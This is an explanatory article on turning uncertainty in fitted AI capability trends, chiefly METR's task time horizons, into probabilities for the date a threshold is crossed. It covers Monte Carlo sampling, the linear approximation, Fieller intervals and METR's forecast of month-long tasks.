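# From a fitted trend to the probability of a date: parameter uncertainty in AI capability forecasts

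## What it means to carry uncertainty from a trend to a date

Trend extrapolation is a common way to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities. A forecaster fits a curve to several years of capability measurements and extends it until it reaches a chosen level. The curve's parameters, such as its steepness, are estimated from limited and noisy data, so the forecaster never knows them exactly. Propagating parameter uncertainty means converting it into a probability that the level will be reached by a given date. The forecaster draws many plausible curves, extends each one, and calculates the fraction that reach the level by that date.

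The best-known capability trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the trend has influenced investors and helped build support for slowing AI development. The newest evidence from METR's evaluations is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading AI systems can now finish software tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

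Suppose someone asks for the chance that AI systems will manage month-long software tasks by the end of 2027. A month holds about 167 working hours and a week about 40, so going from week-long to month-long tasks takes a little over two doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend reaches month-long tasks by early July 2027. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found a slower long-run pace of one doubling every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. At that pace, the trend reaches month-long tasks in January 2028, just after the deadline. A single best-fit line gives one such date but no probability, and it doesn't show whether a small change in slope would be enough to move that date across the deadline.

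### The time horizon

METR measures AI capability by time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that take humans from about one second to 30 hours. They timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. AI systems then attempted each task about eight times.

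For each AI system the researchers fitted a success curve, which relates the probability of success $p$ to task length $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half. If $\beta$ is 1, an AI system with a two-hour horizon succeeds at one-hour tasks two times in three and at four-hour tasks one time in three. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI system runs. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

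The chart plots each AI system's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same height and exponential growth appears as a straight line. The points in the original paper run from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. The doubling time is how long the frontier horizon takes to double, and it stays constant only if growth is exponential. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The method therefore does not force the points onto a line, and the regularity of the trend is an empirical finding.

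### From data to a posterior

A forecaster who wants to extend the chart first has to choose a trend shape, the functional form assumed for capability over time. For exponential growth it is

$$\log_2 h = a + bt$$

where $t$ is the time in years since some reference date, $a$ is the level on that date and $b$ is the number of doublings per year. The doubling time is then $1/b$ years. A further parameter, $\sigma$, describes how far individual AI systems typically fall from the line.

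Bayesian statistics treats the parameters as uncertain and assigns probabilities to their possible values. The prior expresses how plausible each combination of values was before the data came in; a forecaster might, for example, give little weight to doubling times under a month or over five years. The likelihood is the probability of the observed points if a given combination were true. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the total is one, produces the posterior, the joint probability distribution of the parameters given the data, the prior and the trend shape:

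$$P(a, b, \sigma \mid \text{data, shape}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid a, b, \sigma, \text{shape}) \times P(a, b, \sigma \mid \text{shape})$$

A credible interval is a range that holds a stated share of the posterior, such as 95%. A draw is one complete set of parameter values sampled from the posterior. The values must be sampled together because the parameters depend on one another. If $a$ is the level in 2019, a line that starts lower has to climb faster to pass near the later points, so low values of $a$ go with high values of the slope $b$. Picking $a$ and $b$ separately, each from its own credible interval, would lose this pairing and produce many lines that miss the data.

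### From draws to a crossing probability

The crossing date is the date at which the extended trend reaches a chosen threshold. Nobody measures it; it follows from the parameters by arithmetic, which makes it a derived quantity. For a threshold of $H$ hours on an exponential trend, it is

$$t^* = \frac{\log_2 H - a}{b}$$

Monte Carlo propagation repeats this calculation for many sets of parameters, say 10,000, drawn from the posterior. Each draw gives a crossing date. The crossing probability, or the probability that the threshold has been reached by a stated date, is the share of draws that cross by then. If 6,200 of the 10,000 cross by the end of 2027, the crossing probability is 62%, with a random sampling error of about half a percentage point. The procedure does not need linearised propagation, which approximates the error of a date from how the date changes with the parameters near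 their best-fit values.

Many forecasts built on METR's data use a bootstrap instead of a Bayesian posterior. The analyst creates thousands of artificial datasets by resampling the real one, refits the trend to each, and measures how much the results vary. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times, resampling task families, then tasks, then individual runs. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

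A bootstrap interval describes how far the estimate would move if someone had gathered a different dataset in the same way, whereas a posterior describes which parameter values are plausible given the data in hand and a prior. The two are often close when there is plenty of data and the prior is weak, but a dozen or so frontier AI systems is a small sample. A bootstrap also varies only what the analyst resamples. The interval of 166 to 240 days reflects different tasks and different runs by the same AI systems, and leaves out the possibility that other AI systems would have shown another pace. Treating the share of refits that cross the threshold by a given date as the probability of reaching it by then therefore requires an extra assumption, which is sometimes reasonable.

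### Four sources of uncertainty

Anthropic released the AI system Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March, METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, after correcting a mistake in the statistical analysis that had inflated the first estimate. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, was released two and a half months earlier and had a horizon of about five hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At one doubling every 207 days, the horizon should have grown from five hours to about six and a half. The gap between six and a half hours and 12 has four possible explanations, each with different consequences for a forecast.

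The pace may have been faster all along than the fitted value. This is parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers in a trend whose shape is taken as given. It tends to shrink as data points accumulate, and its effect on a date grows with the number of doublings left before the threshold. The difference between 166 and 240 days per doubling shifts the crossing date by about five months over the two doublings between a week and a month, and by two years over ten doublings.

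Claude Opus 4.6 may also have been an unusually strong release. Individual AI systems scatter above and below any smooth trend, and a forecaster has to decide whether to include that scatter. The crossing date is when the trend line reaches a given horizon, but people who ask about month-long tasks usually want to know when the first AI system will manage them, and that system is likely to be above the line. If horizons double every seven months, an AI system half a doubling above the trend gets there three and a half months before the trend does. Adding a random deviation of size $\sigma$ to each draw accounts for this.

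The 12-hour figure may also be wrong. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because its suite contained few tasks of that length. When METR (2026) introduced the suite, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. A March 2026 METR research note describes the choice of tasks as the largest source of error in the horizons, often a factor of two in either direction. In an earlier METR note about Claude Opus 4.5, whose published horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the writer had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

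Much of this measurement error is common to all the points. A suite that happens to be easy for AI systems raises every horizon together, which lifts the line without changing its slope much. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than the horizon of any particular AI system. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar view after carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Crossing dates are less robust than the slope because they also depend on the level of the line. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a crossing date by a little over four months at the current pace.

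The straight line may also be the wrong curve, because growth may have been speeding up. Shape uncertainty is uncertainty about which trend shape, if any of those considered, describes the future. Growth might be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, or saturating, with progress levelling off. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Two doublings then take 13.3 months, compared with 14 on the exponential trend, a difference that scatter in the data would easily hide. Ten doublings take about 46 months, compared with 70. The total stays under 70 months however many doublings follow, so this curve reaches an infinite time horizon at a finite date.

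Past data give some evidence about the shape of the trend. METR found that an exponential fitted the AI systems released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. It rejected a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then flattens, because there was no sign of slowing and because small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". But the curve that best fits past data may not fit later data. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses a simulation with a parameter for how superexponential the growth of time horizons will be. According to the earlier METR note, changing that parameter alone can move the arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data with which to estimate it.

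### Probabilities that depend on a shape

Every posterior is conditional on the assumed trend shape, so "shape" appears to the right of the bar in each term of the formula above. If that shape is wrong, more data may not reveal the mistake. Extra points can narrow the posterior around the best of the wrong curves, and 10,000 draws will then cluster tightly around a wrong date. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty about when AI will be able to do month-long tasks to future changes in the trend and doubts about whether their test tasks resemble real work, neither of which their resampling covered. The November 2026 update gives some support to the doubts about test tasks. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that AI systems designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, even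 though progress on automatically checkable tasks remained exponential.

A change in beliefs about a trend's shape can also change a published probability quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had assigned a 50% chance to a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human ones working without AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all called its arrival in 2027 "likely". They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI. That estimate is evidence about whether the trend is bending, which sampling from an exponential posterior could not have provided. Sampling is routine, but it is harder to judge when to believe the resulting probability,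 because the draws vary only the parameters of the chosen shape.

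## A worked example: one exponential trend and two thresholds

This example assumes that the frontier time horizon is 16 hours today and grows exponentially, doubling three times a year. These numbers are invented but close to real ones. In May 2026, METR began warning that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours. Three doublings a year is slightly slower than the doubling every 3.6 months mentioned above.

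Today's level and the growth rate both have normally distributed errors, and the two errors are independent. The standard deviation for the level is 0.5 doublings, a factor of 1.4 in either direction, so the true horizon has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 11 and 23 hours. The standard deviation for the growth rate is 0.5 doublings a year, which gives a 95% interval of about two to four doublings a year, or a doubling every three to six months. Because the errors are independent, learning that today's horizon is longer than expected would not change the estimate of the growth rate.

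The near threshold is one work-month, or 167 hours, which is 3.38 doublings above 16 hours. The far threshold is 125 work-years of 2,000 hours each. That makes 250,000 hours, which is 13.93 doublings away. If $d$ is the distance in doublings and $b$ is the number of doublings per year, the crossing date in years from now is

$$T = \frac{d}{b}$$

With the best estimates, the trend reaches the near threshold after 1.13 years and the far one after 4.64.

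### The procedure

To turn the two errors into a distribution of dates:

1. Set time zero at today, so that $a$ is the base-2 logarithm of today's horizon in hours. It has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The growth rate $b$ has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5.
2. Draw one value of each. Suppose they are 4.3 and 2.6, which means a horizon of about 20 hours today and 2.6 doublings a year.
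3. Subtract $a$ from the logarithm of the threshold to get the distance $d$. The far threshold has a logarithm of 17.93, so the distance in this draw is 13.63 doublings.
4. If $b$ is positive, divide $d$ by $b$. This draw crosses after 5.24 years. If $b$ is zero or negative, record "never".
5. Repeat the steps $N$ times and sort the dates.
6. For any deadline, the crossing probability is the share of all draws that cross by then. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the sorted dates are the ends of a 95% credible interval.

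The international guidance on this method is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), also known as JCGM 101, a supplement to the standard guide on measurement uncertainty from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). It divides the work into formulating the problem, propagating the distributions and summarising the result. Only the formulation requires knowledge of the subject. In this example, that means choosing an exponential trend, the two means and the two standard deviations, and assuming that the two quantities are independent. The rest is arithmetic that a computer can do to any precision required.

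### The linear approximation

Linearised propagation replaces the draws with two slopes, both taken at the best estimates. If today's level is one doubling higher, the crossing comes $1/b$ years sooner. A small increase in the growth rate brings it forward by $d/b^2$ years for each extra doubling per year. Multiplying each standard deviation by the corresponding slope, squaring and adding produces the variance of the date:

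$$\text{Var}(T) \approx \frac{s_a^2}{b^2} + \frac{d^2 s_b^2}{b^4}$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations of the level and the growth rate. For the near threshold, the two terms are 0.028 and 0.035, so the standard deviation is 0.25 years. For the far threshold, the first term is still 0.028 but the second is 0.60, so the standard deviation is 0.79 years. Uncertainty about today's level accounts for almost half of the variance for the near threshold (3.38 doublings) and about 4% for the far one (13.93 doublings). Measuring current AI systems more precisely would therefore make the near forecast much more precise but barely improve the far one.

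The approximation then treats the date as normal, so its 95% interval is the best estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations.

### The exact distribution

For this trend the exact answer also has a formula. Instead of asking when the line reaches the threshold, one can ask whether it is above the threshold at a chosen time $t$. The height of the line at that time is $a + bt$. This is a sum of normal quantities, so it is normal too, with variance $s_a^2 + t^2 s_b^2$. A rising line that is above the threshold at time $t$ must have crossed it by then. The crossing probability is therefore

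$$P(T \le t) = \Phi\left(\frac{bt - d}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + t^2 s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $b$ and $d$ are the best estimates and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable falls below a point $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, gives the same formula for any ratio of two normal quantities, provided the denominator is always positive. Marsaglia first needed the formula in the early 1960s for a medical problem in which the lifespan of red blood cells depended on where a fitted line met an axis. In a forecast, a positive denominator means a rising trend. In this example, a growth rate of zero is six standard deviations below the mean, so the chance of a flat or falling trend is about one in a billion.

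| | One work-month | 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in doublings | 3.38 | 13.93 |
| Median crossing date, in years from now | 1.13 | 4.64 |
| 95% interval, linearised | 0.64–1.62 | 3.09–6.20 |
| 95% interval, exact | 0.72–1.80 | 3.47–6.93 |

Both methods give the same median, because the exact probability reaches one half when $bt$ equals $d$. The exact intervals start and end later than those from the other method. For the near threshold, the difference is one or two months. For the far threshold, it is about four and a half months at the early end and nine at the late end.

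The linear approximation and the exact formula differ far more in their tail probabilities than in their intervals. The chance of reaching 125 work-years within three years is about 1.9% by the approximation and 0.1% by the exact formula, a factor of about 20. The chance of not reaching it within seven years is 0.15% by the approximation and 2.3% by the exact formula.

Most draws would give the exact figures without the formula, so the formula is mainly a check here. Most other trend shapes have no such formula, but the six steps still work with a different calculation in step 4.

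### Why late dates stretch further than early ones

The skew comes from dividing by the growth rate. At three doublings a year, the far threshold is 4.64 years away. At four a year it is 3.48 years away, or 14 months sooner, but at two a year it is 6.97 years away, or 28 months later. An error in the growth rate therefore shifts the date more if the true rate is lower than estimated than if it is higher by the same amount, and this imbalance grows with the size of the error.

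The linear approximation shifts the date by about 19 months for each change of one doubling per year in the pace, whether the pace rises or falls. Reaching the far threshold in three years requires 4.64 doublings a year, which is 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. The approximation puts the required pace at 4.06, or 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. Three years at that pace would give only 12.2 doublings and bring the horizon to about 37 work-years, rather than the required 125.

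The skew depends on which quantity has symmetric errors. If a forecaster instead assigned a normal distribution to the doubling time, and knew today's level exactly, the time until the crossing would be the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time, so the crossing date would have no skew. The example puts the normal errors in the slope because fitting a straight line to log horizons produces roughly normal errors there, but a forecaster who sets a prior by judgement also chooses the skew.

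### When the approximation is good enough

Several rules of thumb disagree about this example. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, discusses how to find where a fitted line reaches a given value, a problem laboratories face when they calibrate instruments. Franz simulated ratios with known true values and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true value. The linear method did well when the standard deviation of the denominator was less than a third of its mean. Here the denominator is the growth rate, and its standard deviation is one sixth of its mean, well within that limit.

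Marsaglia's rule gives the opposite result. Under the rule, a ratio of independent normal quantities is close to normal if the denominator is more than 4 standard deviations from zero and the numerator is less than about 2.26. The growth rate, which is the denominator, meets the first condition at 6 standard deviations, but the distances to the near and far thresholds, which are the numerators, fail the second at 6.8 and 27.9.

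The two rules measure different things. The linearised interval for the far threshold runs from 3.09 to 6.20 years and contains 92.9% of the exact distribution's probability, which is close enough to 95% for many purposes. But 6.9% lies after the interval and only 0.2% before it. Franz's test counts misses on both sides together, so too many on one side can offset too few on the other.

JCGM (2008), the parent guide to the linear method, similarly accepts a symmetric interval for a slightly skewed quantity, because the probability lost on one side is offset by the probability gained on the other. It makes an exception when errors in one direction do more harm. This exception often applies to AI forecasts. Someone preparing safeguards for a dangerous capability has more to lose if it arrives early than if it arrives late, and so needs a separate probability for the early tail.

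OIML recommends Monte Carlo when the linear approximation is inadequate or the result is far from normal, for instance because it is markedly asymmetric. When there is doubt, it advises running both methods and checking that the ends of their intervals agree to within half a unit in the last meaningful digit of the standard deviation. The Monte Carlo draws have standard deviations of about 0.3 and 0.9 years, so with one meaningful digit the tolerance is 0.05 years. The ends differ by 0.09 and 0.18 years for the near threshold and by 0.37 and 0.74 years for the far one, so the approximation fails the test at both. Since the draws take a computer a fraction of a second, there is little reason to use the approximation for dates.

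### How many draws

A crossing probability estimated from $N$ independent draws has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $p$ is the true probability. For the 29% chance of reaching the near threshold within a year, 10,000 draws keep the error to about half a percentage point.

Estimating the probability of a rare outcome requires more draws. The chance of reaching the far threshold within three years is 0.09%, so only about nine of 10,000 draws will do so. The standard error is 0.03 percentage points, a third of the probability. Reducing the error to a tenth of the probability would take about 110,000 draws. OIML suggests a million draws, which often give a 95% interval correct to one or two significant digits, and describes an adaptive version that adds batches until the results settle.

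The formula assumes independent draws. Forecasters often sample a posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, where each draw starts from the previous one, so neighbouring draws are correlated. Ten thousand correlated draws may carry only as much information as one or two thousand independent ones, so $N$ should then be the smaller number.

### Trends that might not rise

The growth rate in the example is almost certainly positive. A forecaster with little data, or with a new measure of capability, may be less sure of that. If the standard deviation of the growth rate were 1.6 doublings a year instead of 0.5, about 3% of the draws would have a flat or falling trend and would never reach either threshold.

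The statistician E. C. Fieller worked out how to build an interval in such cases in a series of papers between 1932 and 1954. His method takes each possible date in turn and keeps it if the data are compatible with the line being exactly at the threshold then. For independent errors, the dates that survive are those for which

$$(b^2 - q^2 s_b^2)\,t^2 - 2bd\,t + (d^2 - q^2 s_a^2) \le 0$$

where $q$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With the original standard deviations and the far threshold, the quadratic is zero at 3.47 and 6.93 years. These are the ends of the exact interval in the table, although the interpretation differs: Fieller's is a confidence interval, which contains the true date in 95% of repeated datasets.

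If a forecaster had estimated the standard deviations from the scatter of 12 AI systems around the line, $q$ would be larger. JCGM notes that a line fitted to $n$ points leaves $n - 2$ degrees of freedom, so 12 systems leave ten. $q$ is then 2.23, and the far interval widens to 3.35–7.43 years. Bootstrapping doesn't avoid this small-sample problem, since Franz found that bootstrap intervals were slightly too narrow with fewer than 15 data points.

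When the growth rate is less than $q$ standard deviations above zero, the first coefficient of the quadratic is negative and the dates not ruled out no longer form a single interval. With a standard deviation of 1.6, they are all dates later than 2.26 years from now and all dates more than 102 years ago. The past dates come from falling trend lines, which would have been above the threshold in the distant past, so in a forecast they mean that the threshold is never reached.

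von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain this with a picture. Plot the growth rate on the horizontal axis and the distance on the vertical axis, and draw an ellipse around the best estimate to represent the uncertainty. Each crossing date is the steepness of a line from the origin to a point in the ellipse. As long as the ellipse stays clear of the vertical axis, where growth is zero, the steepness has an upper limit. Once the ellipse touches that axis it has none. If the ellipse also contains the origin, because even the distance might be zero, the data rule out no date at all.

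An interval with no end can be a valid result. Von Luxburg and Franz cite proofs that any method that always returns a finite interval for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. The linear approximation is such a method, and with a standard deviation of 1.6 its interval for the far threshold runs from 0.2 years ago to 9.5 years from now. That interval includes dates on which the horizon was about 16 hours and leaves out the possibility that growth is too slow to reach the threshold this century. Franz found a similar case in published data, where Fieller's method put the upper limit of one ratio at 498 and the other methods all put it below 10. They differed so much because the denominator was only just distinguishable from zero.

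Falling trends can also cause a programming error. If $b$ is negative, $d/b$ is a negative number of years, so a program that counts dates before a deadline will count the draw as having already crossed. The program would miscount the three draws in a hundred that never cross. Step 4 avoids this by recording these draws as "never" and keeping them in the denominator when calculating the share that cross. The crossing probability then levels off at 97%, however distant the deadline.

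### Medians instead of means

Trends that rise very slowly can also make the average date differ noticeably between runs of the same program. A draw with a growth rate of 0.01 doublings a year reaches the far threshold after 1,393 years, which adds 0.14 years to the average date in a sample of 10,000. With a standard deviation of 1.6, a sample of that size will contain about four draws with growth rates between zero and 0.01, and the slowest of them may add a year or more.

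More draws don't solve the problem, because a ratio of normal quantities has no theoretical mean or standard deviation. Growth rates close to zero produce dates so remote that the average never settles. Even the original example has no mean in the strict sense, but its one-in-a-billion chance of a flat trend is too small to affect a simulation in practice. Ten thousand draws from it will average about 4.79 years, slightly later than the median of 4.64 because the distribution is skewed.

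Medians, other percentiles and crossing probabilities avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the draws, so 1,393 years, a million years and "never" all count equally as later than the deadline. OIML similarly says that an interval is always available, even for a distribution without a mean. A forecaster should report the median, a few crossing probabilities and the share of draws that never cross. If that share exceeds one half, the median is "never".

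### Parameters that depend on one another

The level and the growth rate are independent in this example only because time zero is today. If the forecaster puts time zero two years ago, the lines are the same, but each starts from its level at that time, which is today's level minus two years of growth. This starting level has a mean of 15 minutes and a standard deviation of 1.12 doublings. As with the line that started in 2019, low starting levels go with fast growth, here with a correlation of −0.89.

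If the forecaster keeps each starting level paired with its own growth rate, every draw produces the same crossing date as before. If a second forecaster copies the means and standard deviations from a published table and samples the starting level and growth rate separately, the 95% interval for the near threshold widens from 0.72–1.80 years to 0.12–2.88 years. The chance of reaching it within six months rises from 0.04% to 13%.

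The exact formula can handle correlated parameters if its denominator includes their covariance, which is the correlation $\rho$ multiplied by both standard deviations:

$$\sqrt{s_a^2 + 2t\rho s_a s_b + t^2 s_b^2}$$

A positive correlation between the slope and today's level widens the interval, and a negative one narrows it, so ignoring the correlation can make the interval too narrow or too wide. When both come from a line fitted to past releases, the correlation is positive, because a steeper line through the middle of the data ends higher. For releases spread evenly over time, it is about 0.87. With that correlation and the original standard deviations, the interval for the near threshold would be 0.62 to 2.12 years rather than 0.72 to 1.80. Assuming independence is reasonable only if most of the error in today's level comes from something that shifts all the points together, such as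 an unusually easy task suite.

Calibration laboratories face the same issue. GTC's *Calibration of a thermometer (GUM H3)*, an example from the documentation of an uncertainty-calculation software library, fits a line to 11 readings. The intercept and slope have a correlation of −0.93. At 30 °C, ten degrees from the reference point, the line gives a correction of −0.149 °C with a standard uncertainty of 0.004 °C. Treating the intercept and slope as independent would raise that uncertainty to 0.007 °C.

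The remedy is to save whole draws. A table of means and standard deviations is not enough to reproduce a crossing probability unless it also includes the correlations, and even those are not enough when the posterior is far from normal.

### The trend and the first AI system to cross

All the dates so far are when the trend line crosses a threshold, and the first AI system to reach that threshold will often do so earlier. To forecast when that happens, each draw needs a schedule of future releases and a random deviation from the trend for each one. The result of each draw is then the date of the first release above the threshold.

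Suppose for simplicity that the level and growth rate are exactly 16 hours and three doublings a year. Suppose also that a new frontier AI system comes out every month, and that the systems scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The trend reaches the near threshold after 13.5 months, so the chance that it has crossed by 12 months is zero, but the chance that at least one AI system has crossed by then is 34%. If a system comes out every two months instead, that chance falls to 25%, because there are fewer releases that could be unusually strong.

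At this pace, a lead of half a doubling brings the crossing date forward by two months, however distant the threshold is. Two months matters for a threshold about a year away but is small compared with the three-and-a-half-year interval for the far threshold. Errors in the growth rate, by contrast, shift the date more the further away the threshold is, and they would accumulate differently if the growth rate varied from year to year.

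A published measurement comes even later. METR cautions that its list is not a complete record of the most capable AI systems, and in mid-2026 the list had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can follow much later. A forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks by a given date could therefore refer to when the trend line reaches that length, when the first AI system can do such tasks, or when the first such result is published. In this example, the choice could change the answer by several months.

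## METR's 2025 forecast of month-long tasks

In the paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to software tasks that take a person a month. If the trend continues and the results carry over to real work, they expect an AI system to be able to complete such tasks around mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. When they used only AI systems from 2024 and 2025, the dates were about two years earlier.

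METR chose a month for two reasons. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued that an AI that could outperform most experts given a month for a task would also beat people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after roughly a month, so an AI system with that horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires. The threshold counts only working hours, which makes it 167 hours, more than five times the length of the longest task in the original suite.

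The forecast extends a least-squares line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes. The month-long horizon of 167 hours is about 257 times as long, or eight doublings. At 207 days each, these take four and a half years, reaching that horizon in mid-2029.

In this calculation, the date is more sensitive to an error in the doubling time than to an equal error in o1's horizon. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be four and a half years later. If o1's true horizon were half the measured one, the trend would need one more doubling, which would delay the date by about seven months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the paper, calculates that a tenfold error in the horizons would shift the date by only about two years.

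### Ten thousand perturbations

To test the date, Kwa and colleagues altered their data at random, refitted the line and recorded when it reached 167 hours. They did this 10,000 times for each of several sources of error. Each source has its own row in their sensitivity figure, with a box around the middle half of the dates and whiskers at the 10th and 90th percentiles. The rows vary the following:

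- Tasks: two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, so a different selection of tasks would have produced different horizons.
- Runs: the same AI system may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next.
- AI systems: the line rests on only about a dozen frontier systems, so the researchers resampled those too.
- Weighting and regularisation: a task from a family of $n$ similar tasks normally gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a mild penalty (regularisation) discourages extreme success curves. The researchers tried ten combinations of settings, with and without the weighting and with penalties between 0.01 and 0.2.
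- Human times: the researchers multiplied each task's length by a random factor, based on how much people's times actually varied.

METR then combined these sources into two overall distributions, one for the whole period and one for 2024–2025 alone. In an earlier version of the paper, METR attributed most of the spread to the tasks and runs.

Noise in the human times had little effect because independent errors across 170 tasks largely cancel out. Errors shared by all the tasks don't cancel, but they mostly shift the line up or down. In a METR (2026) note on the limitations of time horizons, one of the paper's main authors estimates that averaging human times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would increase task lengths by about 25%. At 207 days per doubling, that would move the forecast date by about two months.

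Errors that depend on a task's length are more serious because they can change the slope. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which annotators had estimated completion times. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and about 60-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers suspect that the annotators underestimated the easiest problems, which would make the weaker AI systems look worse than they were and steepen the trend. The researchers had assigned 3.9 minutes to the shortest category, but their own testers averaged 33 minutes on four problems from it. Nobody has timed most of the long tasks in METR's own suite, so their lengths are estimates. Tom Cunningham, a colleague credited in the METR note, pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration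 in 2025. The random factors in the sensitivity figure are independent of task length, so they cannot reproduce such an error.

### Why the interval is only two years wide

The data cover nearly 12 doublings over six years, and the forecast adds only about eight more. With this much data, the perturbations change the slope only modestly. Kwa and colleagues say the interval is narrow because their analysis gives a low probability to a doubling time much longer than eight months. Eight doublings from o1 at eight months each would end in spring 2030, close to the later end of the interval.

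The fit to each perturbed dataset is also a straight line, so the interval does not account for growth that is steady until 2027 and then slows down or speeds up.

Adding one AI system, OpenAI's o3, moved the central estimate from late 2029 in an earlier version of the paper to mid-2029 in the current one. This system lies significantly above the long-run trend line (p = 0.006). The shift of about half a year is a quarter of the width of the 80% interval.

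### How this differs from sampling a posterior

As in the worked example above, the procedure refits the trend many times and calculates a crossing date from each resulting line. Each date is based on a slope and level from the same refit.

But the resulting dates are not draws from a posterior. In the weighting and regularisation row, the spread depends on which ten combinations the researchers chose, and the plausibility of each combination is not inferred from the data. In the human-times row, the random factors add more error to recorded times that already contain errors. This tests whether the date is sensitive to noise, but it doesn't estimate the true task lengths. A Bayesian analysis would treat those lengths as unknown and infer them together with the other parameters.

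METR's analysis also works in stages. It converts human times into task lengths, then estimates each AI system's horizon, then fits the line. The final fit gives every horizon equal weight, regardless of how precisely the researchers measured it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis loses some information between stages, and leave credible intervals for the overall forecast to future work. A full posterior for a straight line through the same points might well give similar dates, while choosing different points changes the dates much more.

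### The choice of fitting window

In exploratory work, METR's researchers first measured nine AI systems from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time of about six months, with very wide error bars. When they kept only the systems from 2024, it fell to about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from these data would be robust, so they created 66 very short tasks, which let them measure systems as far back as GPT-2 and extend the fitting window (the period the data come from) to six years.

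The fitted slope still depends on which years of data are included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger task suite, compares trends from three starting years, using AI systems released up to late 2025. The last two columns of the table below convert the doubling times into the time needed for eight doublings.

| Data from | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, larger suite | Eight doublings, original suite | Eight doublings, larger suite |
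|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 4.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 3.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 2.4 years | 1.9 years |

In the first row, the fit for the larger suite uses the original horizons for the three oldest systems, which METR did not measure again. On either suite, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 makes the forecast date for the threshold about two years earlier, a shift as large as the full width of the 80% interval.

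Resampling the AI systems barely accounts for uncertainty about whether to fit the full window or only the recent data. Suppose the full window contains 12 systems, seven of them from 2024 or 2025. Each bootstrap sample draws 12 systems from that list with replacement. The chance that all 12 draws are recent systems is $(7/12)^{12}$, or about one in 650. The bootstrap therefore gives almost no weight to the possibility that only the recent data are relevant, however likely a forecaster thinks that is.

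The choice of window determines the assumed shape of the trend. Fitting a line through all six years means treating the fast growth since 2024 as scatter around a constant pace. Fitting one through only 2024 and 2025 means assuming that the pace changed around the start of 2024 and that the new pace will last. The chance of month-long tasks by the end of 2027 is below 10% on the full window, since the 80% interval starts in mid-2028, but at least 50% on the recent window, because Kwa and colleagues place half the probability in late 2026 and 2027.

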